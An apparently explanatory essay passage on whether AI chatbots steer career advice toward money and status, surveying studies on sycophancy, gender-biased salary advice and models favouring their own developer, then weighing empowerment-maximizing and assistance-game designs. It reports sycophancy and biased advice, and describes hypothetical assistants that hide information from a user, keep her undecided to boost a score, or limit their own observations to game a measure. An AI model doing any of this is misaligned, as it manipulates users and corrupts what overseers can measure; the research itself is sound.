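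The low rate for connection is more clearly a concern for someone like the farmer, whose way of life depends on his neighbours. But Chen and colleagues didn't ask human advisers to judge the same dilemmas. People who write to a forum about leaving a dull job may have good reason to leave, and a sensible friend might favour growth as often as the models did. The developers of the models in the study have also since released newer ones.

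Questionnaires give different results. *Value Portrait* (2025) measured the values of 44 models and found that most scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction but lower on power, achievement and tradition. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) defines power here as social status, prestige and control over people and resources. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, also reports that models tend to reject power and achievement, but cautions that the tests may not reflect how models behave in realistic settings. Caring for others ranked near the top in the questionnaires but last in the choices models made in the Reddit dilemmas, which supports that caution. The studies used different models and categories, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a chatbot's low score for power is weak evidence about what it would tell Ana.

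### Can a neutral conversation make status matter more?

A chatbot might influence people without recommending anything. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested this with 200 American adults, who wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Before writing, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models not to recommend an action or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed summary written by AI.

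Everyone then answered a questionnaire about their own values. Compared with the readers, those who had chatted moved toward personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, which combines achievement with power, as *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) explains. The difference had almost disappeared after the next task, which participants did without a chatbot.

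This suggests that talking to a chatbot can briefly make success and status matter more to people. But the chat took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time spent thinking may explain some of the effect.

It's also unclear which way such a shift would push someone's advice. In one dilemma, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law to protect the family's reputation. Personal interests favour the job he wants, while social interests favour the more prestigious one. In another, someone must choose between a better-paid, more senior job in a new city and staying where their partner wants to live, so personal interests favour the better-paid job. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which option participants recommended.

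### Biases that look like a lean toward money

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) studied gender in chatbots' salary advice. They sent leading models 86,000 requests for help with job negotiations. The requests described equally qualified men and women. In the main experiment of 80,000 requests, only first names and pronouns signalled gender.

All four models in that experiment suggested higher salaries for men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915. The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women (odds ratios of 2.32 and 2.26, where 1 means no difference) and to stock options and relocation help for men (0.61 and 0.63). These differences closely followed the ratings of 500 American adults, who judged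 which terms suited a traditional breadwinner and which a caregiver.

The study compares users with one another, so it can't detect a push that affects everyone equally. If a chatbot told all its users to ask for $10,000 more than they needed, the gap between men and women would stay the same. Free time is a convergent good too, so the models were steering men and women toward different convergent goods.

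An assistant that maximized the goal count would have no reason to assume that a woman wants parental leave more than a man does. It might still advise them differently if it predicted that employers would treat them differently. But Born and colleagues found that software wrongly guesses what people want, a problem that the designers of empowerment assistants hoped to avoid.

*Where Should I Study?* (2025) reports that a Mistral model recommended universities with high reputation scores to users with "high-class" profiles, and universities with scores 41% lower to users with "low-class" profiles. If the model favored credentials in general, it would have recommended prestigious universities to both groups, and the poorer students might have gained more from them.

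Chatbots may also favour particular employers. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a research engineer with a job offer asks for research papers about which features of a job matter in such a decision. Anthropic's models gave substantially different answers depending on whether Anthropic was the engineer's current employer or the company making the offer. OpenAI's models showed no such bias toward their own company, and Gemini showed a slight bias in the opposite direction. The bias came partly from which papers the models chose and partly from how they interpreted the same paper. Because the cited papers are real, a user who checked them might never notice the bias.

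*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that chatbots' emphasis on AI could narrow the subjects people study, the careers they consider and the investments they make. A push toward AI jobs could easily look like a push toward money, because many of those jobs pay well. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to include well-paid jobs unrelated to AI in their tests.

### When chatbots encourage the risky plan

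Some evidence suggests that today's chatbots don't lean toward money and credentials. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models on plans with little evidence behind them, such as quitting a job to write full-time, or moving abroad after spending one month there, with about a year's savings but no job or visa. Five of the six models endorsed such plans more readily when the user expressed emotion, even though the facts were the same. The sixth, Claude Opus, showed no significant change.

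This experiment shows that a chatbot can be too ready to support a particular goal. Someone who poured out her feelings about the music school might get encouragement when she needed to see the enrolment figures. The users were invented, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone quit a job on a chatbot's advice.

Anthropic has measured sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, in real conversations. It sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, users asked what they should do in their personal lives, including questions about careers and money. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

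A sycophantic chatbot would steer users toward whatever they already seem to prefer. It would recommend the school if Ana sounded determined to run it, and law if she called law the sensible choice. Researchers who found chatbots recommending well-paid jobs would therefore need to check what users had already said they preferred.

### What real conversations can reveal

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Its estimates imply that about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Software development made up about 40% of use but carried little risk of disempowerment. A chatbot that decided for Ana could count as disempowering under the study's non-mathematical definition, whether it chose law or the school.

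*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) cites a large analysis in which users sometimes gave higher ratings to disempowering exchanges, such as those where a chatbot wrote a sensitive personal message for them word for word. Training a model on user approval could therefore teach it to decide things for people, though not necessarily to choose the better-paid option.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses language models to write test questions and grade chatbots on six behaviours that support human agency. It found low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. The average is of limited use to somebody like Ana, because a chatbot could do well on most of the six behaviours and still favour law whenever it gave an opinion.

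*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines the values that Claude expresses in conversations with real users. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, these values depend on the task and partly mirror the user's own. This makes conversation logs hard to interpret, because frequent talk of ambition may reflect the users' ambitions more than any tendency of Claude's.

The question matters in practice because people act on chatbots' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But none of these studies measures how often chatbots put money, credentials or status ahead of a goal the user has stated.

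### A direct test

Researchers could measure this with matched requests. Suppose Ana describes her two offers to a chatbot and asks which to take. In one version she states no preference, in another she adds that she has always wanted to run the music school, and in a third that she has always wanted to be a judge. The rest of the message stays the same, including the pay, the deadline and her chance of success at each.

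Raters would then record whether each answer supports the teacher's stated goal, postpones it or replaces it. Postponement needs its own category because advice such as "Qualify as a lawyer first, then open your school" can sound supportive, even though she wants an answer this summer.

Comparing the school with the judgeship would distinguish a tendency to favor convergent goods from other habits. The figures below are invented to show patterns researchers might find.

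| Chatbot's habit | Advice postpones or replaces the school | Advice postpones or replaces the judgeship | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Ignores what the user wants and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Leans toward money, credentials and status | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Leans toward unusual ambitions | 5% | 40% | −35 points |

The version with no stated preference would show what the chatbot recommends by default and whether it asks Ana what she wants before answering. Researchers would need about 290 different situations for each version to detect a difference between rates of 30% and 20% by the usual statistical standards. Asking about Ana 290 times would only show how the chatbot answers questions about music schools.

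Much of the material for this test already exists. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* supplies questions that set research careers against better-paid work, and *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) supplies others about quitting a job or having a child. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) includes instructions that make a model choose between two paths in two to four sentences. They also tell the model to be "practical". Researchers should probably remove that word because it may favour the salaried job. They should also run the test without these instructions, because a chatbot that has to choose can't ask a question first.

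Researchers could score answers by adapting the method in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026), which looks for answers in which reassurance displaces practical help. Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 answers from 18 models without knowing which model wrote each one, and independent raters largely agreed with them on a sample. Their main measure would miss a detour into law, because detailed instructions for applying to law school are practical help. But they also score, from 0 to 3, how far an answer advances the user's stated goal, and that score would detect the detour.

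Human advisers should answer the same requests, and the raters shouldn't know which answers came from people. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) offers a model, having taken popular posts from a self-improvement forum, generated AI replies and asked experts to compare them with the top-rated human comments. For Ana, the human advisers should include people who run music schools as well as career advisers, because each group may favour the path it knows. If these advisers told her to postpone her school as often as chatbots did, the chatbots would be repeating a common human habit. The advice could still be wrong, because human advisers may also overvalue a safe profession.

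*AI Financial Advice* (2026) describes a similar comparison by Rumpf and colleagues of investment recommendations from ordinary people, professional advisers and language models. The models responded far more strongly than the humans did to a client's stated attitude to risk, but their answers also varied a good deal by chance. A user's stated goal might therefore change a chatbot's career advice considerably, but researchers should ask each question several times before concluding that it did.

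Researchers would also have to exclude the other biases. They could leave out names and AI companies, keep the emotional tone constant and set every job in the same city and year, as *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) did when it set its salary questions in Denver in 2024. They could then raise the lawyer's salary in steps while Ana says she already has enough money. If the chatbot became more likely to recommend law as the salary rose, it would be giving weight to money she had said she didn't need.

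If chatbots did favor money, credentials or status, the cause would still be uncertain. Ariel and Laban compared versions of OLMo-2, an open model, from different stages of training. When users were distressed and also faced a practical constraint, reassurance displaced help in 52.3% of answers after the model had trained on example answers. That fell to 13.8% after the model had trained on people's preferences between answers. The same comparison could show whether a model favored law before it trained on people's preferences or only afterwards. Researchers could also test whether the question's wording affects the answer by replacing "the sensible choice" with "the other choice".

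## How could an assistant widen a person's options without steering them?

Ana's assistant recommends law because it counts every end on its list equally, and law would let her pursue more of them. Researchers have proposed several ways to change this, some in the same papers that propose maximizing empowerment. This section applies each change to Ana's two offers.

### Learning which ends matter

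Heitzig and Potham suggest multiplying each end's term in the goal count by the probability that the person wants that end, and updating the probabilities as evidence comes in:

score = log₂ (p₁C₁^ζ + p₂C₂^ζ + … + p_N C_N^ζ)

If all the probabilities are equal, this ranks situations the same way the plain goal count does. If one goal has a probability of 1, the assistant maximizes her chance of reaching it. A designer can place the assistant anywhere between these extremes by setting how fast it learns and how fast it forgets.

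Suppose the assistant starts at 10% for each of Ana's ten ends, and she then says she wants to run the school. If 90% of people who want a school would say so, and 5% of people who want something else would say the same, the probability that she wants the school rises to 67%. The school is the better advice above 50%, so the assistant would tell her to take it. If the assistant also moved its probabilities a tenth of the way back toward equality each year, because people change, its estimate would fall to 47% after four years of hearing nothing more from her. It would then recommend law again if both offers were still open.

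This change brings back the errors of goal inference. A goal that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Behaviour can also mislead. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* points out that people often don't know their preferences ahead of time, and that observers often watch people who are still learning what they want. If Ana spent a month in a law office to find out whether she could bear it, an assistant that assumed she already knew would raise its estimate that she wanted to work in law.

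Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment. In their grid world, the helper that inferred goals sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person wanted. They note that switching to empowerment then would free the person, because moving the block away lets them reach more squares. A block is easy to move back, but if Ana loses the lease on the chapel because the assistant guessed wrong, it may have no way to recover the lease.

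### Allowing for human limits

The goal count already depends on how well a person chooses, so Heitzig and Potham's assistant would offer only about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β is the person's accuracy in choosing and ζ is the weight on reliability. A β of 2 makes her about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular alternative. If ζ is also 2, the best menu has about 6 options.

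| Options on the menu | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Goal count with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 10 | 45% | 1.02 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

Ana would therefore see about six of her ten ends, but the formula doesn't determine which six. If the assistant chose them without knowing what she wanted, the school would be on the menu 60% of the time, and her overall chance of picking it would be 36%. With all ten in front of her, it would be 45%. The shorter menu scores higher only because ζ = 2 gives extra weight to reliability, and people whose ends are missing from it are worse off.

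Heitzig and Potham observe that the assistant also has a reason to question orders, because a person may give one by mistake and can't change her mind once the assistant has carried out an irreversible order. In their example, which replaces β with a fixed rate of mistakes, the assistant decides in advance how many times it will ask for confirmation and promises to obey if she confirms each time. If she doesn't, the process starts again.

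Suppose she makes a mistake 10% of the time, and γ_h, the discount factor for reaching her goals, is 0.99 per step. Her discounted chance of getting what she meant is 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two, so it asks once. It doesn't keep asking forever, because she would then never reach her goal, and a goal she can't reach adds nothing to her score.

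If Ana told this assistant to accept the teacher's offer, it would ask whether she was sure and then send the letter, which is only a small inconvenience for her. But the example assumes that the assistant is designed to maximize only her immediate power. If it also took her later power into account, it might ask more often, since each delay keeps both offers open a little longer. Asking her to confirm also doesn't undo the influence of any advice she heard before she gave the order.

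Designers can change that advice through the discount factors. Lowering γ_h gives more weight to ends Ana can reach soon. Suppose the school and the choir are available immediately and everything that law offers is ten years away. With ζ = 1, the assistant switches to recommending the school once γ_h is below about 0.88 a year, and with ζ = 2 it switches below about 0.95. A separate factor, γ_r, sets the weight given to her power in later years, so lowering it makes the assistant less likely to sacrifice her present options for future ones. Either change might help Ana, but it could also produce the wrong advice for someone in her position who dreamed of becoming a judge.

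### Letting her pick the plan

An assistant could also prepare several plans and let Ana choose. Heitzig and Potham imagine a machine with a fixed number of buttons. It labels each button with a plan and commits to carrying out whichever one the person selects. To find good plans, it could group possible goals that one plan would serve well, work out the best plan for each group, and repeat until the groups stop changing.

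Suppose Ana's assistant has one button for the school and one for law. If she knows what she wants and presses the right button, her chances are 1 for the school, 1 for the choir and 0.8 for each professional end. These chances add up to 8.4, or 3.07 bits, compared with 2.77 bits if the assistant sends her into law. The goal count is therefore higher when she is given the choice, even though it contains no information about which button she will press.

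Heitzig and Potham's example again concerns an assistant that cares mainly about the person's immediate power. An assistant that looks further ahead could have a reason to leave the school off the machine. If all ten ends are equally likely, two people in ten would press the school button, and each would then score 1 bit instead of 2.77. Including that button gains 0.30 bits on the day of the choice but loses an average of 0.35 bits in every later year. This concern is an inference from the formula, but it suggests that designers should require the assistant to include any plan the person asks for.

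In an earlier version of the framework, Heitzig and Potham give the assistant another reason to make promises. They assume that people plan for the worst thing the assistant hasn't ruled out, so ruling things out increases what people can count on. They say this assumption is there to create the incentive and isn't meant to be realistic.

### Measuring what she actually does

Effective empowerment measures a person's influence based on their present behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* argues that measuring influence this way helps people reach the states they want, not just as many states as possible.

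It could work well for Ana. Suppose she spends her evenings choosing pieces for pupils, booking rooms and ringing parents, and never looks into law school. The assistant would try to increase the effect of the decisions she already makes, perhaps by finding her a second practice room. Law school would add little, because nothing she currently does would use it.

But the method would also strengthen habits that have nothing to do with a person's goals. Imagine that Marek wants a boatyard, but he moves his savings between investments every morning and hasn't visited a harbour in years. His trades strongly affect his future bank balance, so the assistant could raise his score by giving him more things to trade. It would have no way to tell whether trading was helping him get a boatyard or had replaced that goal.

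The measure is also higher when a person is undecided. If Ana is equally likely to choose either offer, and they lead to clearly different futures, her choice carries 1 bit of information. If she is 90% likely to take the school, it carries 0.47 bits, and at 99% it carries 0.08. An assistant that could affect her confidence might score higher by keeping her undecided. But her later decisions also count, and running a school involves many of them.

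There are practical obstacles as well. Myers and colleagues note that the assistant needs to see the person's actions and learn by trial and error, which would be a slow way to learn about ten-year careers. They also warn that an assistant that can limit what it observes might raise its score without helping anyone.

### A floor instead of a maximum

The assistant would push Ana toward law less strongly if it didn't always choose the highest-scoring action. Heitzig and Potham designed their system to choose higher-scoring actions more often but not always, because they expect any measure of power to miss something important. At a moderate setting, law's lead of 1.77 bits would make the assistant recommend law 77% of the time and the school 23%. Its advice would be less predictable but no better suited to Ana.

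In their full objective, additional power also counts for less when someone already has a lot. For one person, with the remaining parameters set to 1, each year carries a penalty equal to 1 divided by the sum inside the goal count. Marek's penalty is 1/8 while he has eight ways of life open, so more wealth could never improve his score by more than 1/8 a year. This removes much of the pressure to accumulate. But if he commits to the boatyard, his penalty rises to 1, so the assistant would treat him as if he had never had a choice, even though he chose the life he wants.

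This shape does keep an assistant from sacrificing people with little power for the benefit of others. Heitzig and Potham show that when their inequality parameter ξ is 3, no gain to seven people who have 1 bit of power each can make up for another person's fall from 1 bit to zero.

An assistant could protect a minimum of money, health and freedom for a person, and follow her instructions above that minimum. This would end the pressure to gain more once she had enough. Heitzig and Potham mention using their measure as this kind of constraint on an assistant that helps whoever it works for. They suggest, for example, requiring that people's long-term power not decrease over time or fall below its starting level, but they warn that such a rule might be impossible to satisfy.

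That could happen in Ana's case. With both offers open, she has 3.07 bits. Law would leave her with 2.77 and the school with 1, so a rule against any decrease would forbid both. Letting both offers lapse would presumably be worse. One of Heitzig and Potham's versions counts everyone's power together, so the pupils' gains might make up for some of Ana's loss, but the rule would still depend on how many ends somebody had listed for each person.

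A floor made of specific goods avoids this. Suppose the assistant protects an income of £14,000 a year, access to a doctor, and the legal and practical freedom to leave. If the school would pay Ana £15,000 and she could quit later, the assistant would help her take the job, no matter how many other professions she was turning down. If the school would pay only £11,000, the assistant would point out the £3,000 gap and look for a way to fill it, such as teaching evening classes for adults. It would suggest law only if it couldn't find anything closer to what she wanted.

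### Where would the floor come from?

One possible guide is the basic social minimum that London and Heidari (2023) defend in *Beneficent Intelligence*. Building on Sen's capability approach, they argue that everyone has a right to function above a threshold in several distinct areas of life. Because the thresholds are separate, a large gain in one area can't make up for falling below the minimum in another. A single empowerment score in bits lacks this protection, since control over enough lamps in a cellar could offset the loss of access to a doctor.

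Somebody still has to choose the areas and set the thresholds. Heitzig and Potham object that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile, and that an assistant would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply one. That is a fair objection to a complete theory of the good life, but a floor needs only a short list. Mistakes in that list also matter less, because the floor has no effect on people who are comfortably above it.

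Governments' minimum standards could supply some of the figures. Citizens can argue about these standards in public, which is harder to do with a number chosen inside a company. But a standard designed for ordinary households would classify a monk as poor. His floor should protect his ability to get food, get medical care and leave the monastery, without requiring an income. Letting people set their own floors would solve the monk's problem, but someone who has learned to expect very little might set theirs too low.

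The assistant also needs a rule for when a competent adult chooses to go below the floor. If Ana understands the figures and still wants the school at £11,000, refusing to help her would be hard to defend. The floor could instead limit what the assistant does on its own initiative and require it to warn her. That would protect her from bad advice, but not from her own bad decisions.

London and Heidari's proposal covers more than the minimum. Their model describes what a person can do and be as

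b = f(x; s, c)

where x lists her resources, s describes her society and c describes her own characteristics. The function f is the way she chooses to use what she has. A two-storey house, for example, gives safe shelter to someone with strong legs, but less so as she grows weaker. Her freedom is the set of all the results she could achieve by choosing different resources and uses.

So far the model resembles the goal count. But London and Heidari add that a system is assistive only if it helps a person advance the plans and projects that matter to her, so making up for something she lacks isn't enough on its own. Pressing Ana into law would fail this test, however many options it added, unless law was part of her own plans. They warn that without this condition, well-meant help can turn into unjustified paternalism. They also use the model to identify deception, coercion, exploitation and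 domination.

On this account, an assistant would help Ana plan the school while making sure she kept her basic entitlements. The drawback is that the account doesn't give software an objective to maximize. London and Heidari say they don't currently intend their model to be automated, and they expect serious technical and ethical difficulties if anyone tries. They offer it as a way for designers to examine a system before building it.

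### Asking her

An assistant can follow Ana's plans only if it knows what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the assistance game its standard form. The person and the robot share a reward that only the person knows, so both benefit when the person teaches the robot, and nobody has to add teaching and learning as separate aims. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should conclude that she wants coffee, rather than seek coffee for itself, and it might ask her what the steam button does.

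In one of their examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If the robot knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its best choice is 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it knew θ, it could average 67.8.

Suppose θ is 0.51. Working alone, she should make two paperclips, which are worth 1.02 to her, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that inferred from this that she preferred paperclips would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that she values both about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

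An uncertain robot in this game hedges, much as an empowerment assistant does, but it also has a reason to reduce its uncertainty. If Ana's assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that she wants the school, her answer would raise her chance of getting what she wants from 56% to 91%, as much as the year's wait would, so it should ask. If it is already 99% sure, her answer would add less than one percentage point, and asking might not be worth the interruption.

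Shah and co-authors pointed out in 2020 that such an assistant can take generally useful steps while it waits for an answer. Ana's assistant might ask the teacher for another fortnight, find out whether the law school allows deferrals and collect the documents both would require. These steps keep options open, as an empowerment assistant would, but the assistant no longer has that reason to take them once she answers.

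*AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts this design with training on human feedback. In an assistance game, the assistant's performance depends on what the person really wants and not on her ratings, so it has no incentive to deceive her for a better rating. But *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025) shows that an assistant can still have a reason to interfere with what the person observes if her choices are imperfect in a way that researchers often assume. For instance, an assistant might hide a glossy law school brochure because it expects the brochure to tempt Ana into a mistake. That would also be steering, even if the assistant was right about the temptation.

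Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the person's reward stays fixed and that both sides know the probabilities of the different rewards she might have. Neither assumption is quite true of Ana, who may change over ten years. Heitzig and Potham object that assistance games require an identifiable true utility function. An assistant could partly deal with these problems by asking Ana again while she can still change course, but she can't tell it today what she will want at forty.

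Finding the best strategy is also hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two-player game can be reduced to a planning problem for a single agent, which is much easier to solve but still very hard. Newer work has solved some special cases. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions for problems where a single step can resolve the assistant's uncertainty. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. Ana's decision may be close to the one-step case if she already knows what she wants, since one question could settle it.

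An assistant that knows Ana's goal can still give her bad advice. Dieckow and Murena show in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that suggesting the best action for a task can leave people worse off than no help, because effective help depends on how they make decisions. For example, saving for three years in the city and then opening the school might be the best plan for someone who would follow both steps. If Ana would follow only the first, she would do better without the advice.

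### Combining the designs

| Design | What it would tell Ana | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Learned goal weights | Take the school, once she has said she wants it | Protection from wrong guesses about her ends |
| Short menu | Consider these six ways of life | Any end missing from the menu |
| Confirmation | "Are you sure?", then help with the lease | A little time |
| Lower discount factors | Take the school, because it is closer | Good advice for people with distant ends |
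| Plans she can pick | Choose either, and the assistant will help | Some of her expected power in later years |
| Effective empowerment | Do more of what she already does | Ends she has never tried |
| Floor | Take the school if it covers the basics | Efforts to widen her options above the floor |
| Capability test | Pursue her own plan, with her basic rights secure | An objective that software can maximize |
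| Assistance game | "Which do you want?" | Independence from what she says and does |

Several of these designs work better together. Heitzig and Potham suggest an assistant could play an assistance game with its user while respecting a constraint on human power. Ana's assistant would then ask what she wanted, check that the school met her floor, show her the enrolment figures and help her sign the lease.

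If she didn't know what she wanted, the goal count could help the assistant look for steps that add options without removing any. It might find that the law school would hold her place for a year and that the teacher would let her run the school for a term before she decided. She would keep both offers and learn something about which she preferred. If every step would remove some options, the assistant could explain what she would lose with each, but the number of goals left open wouldn't be a good enough reason to choose for her.
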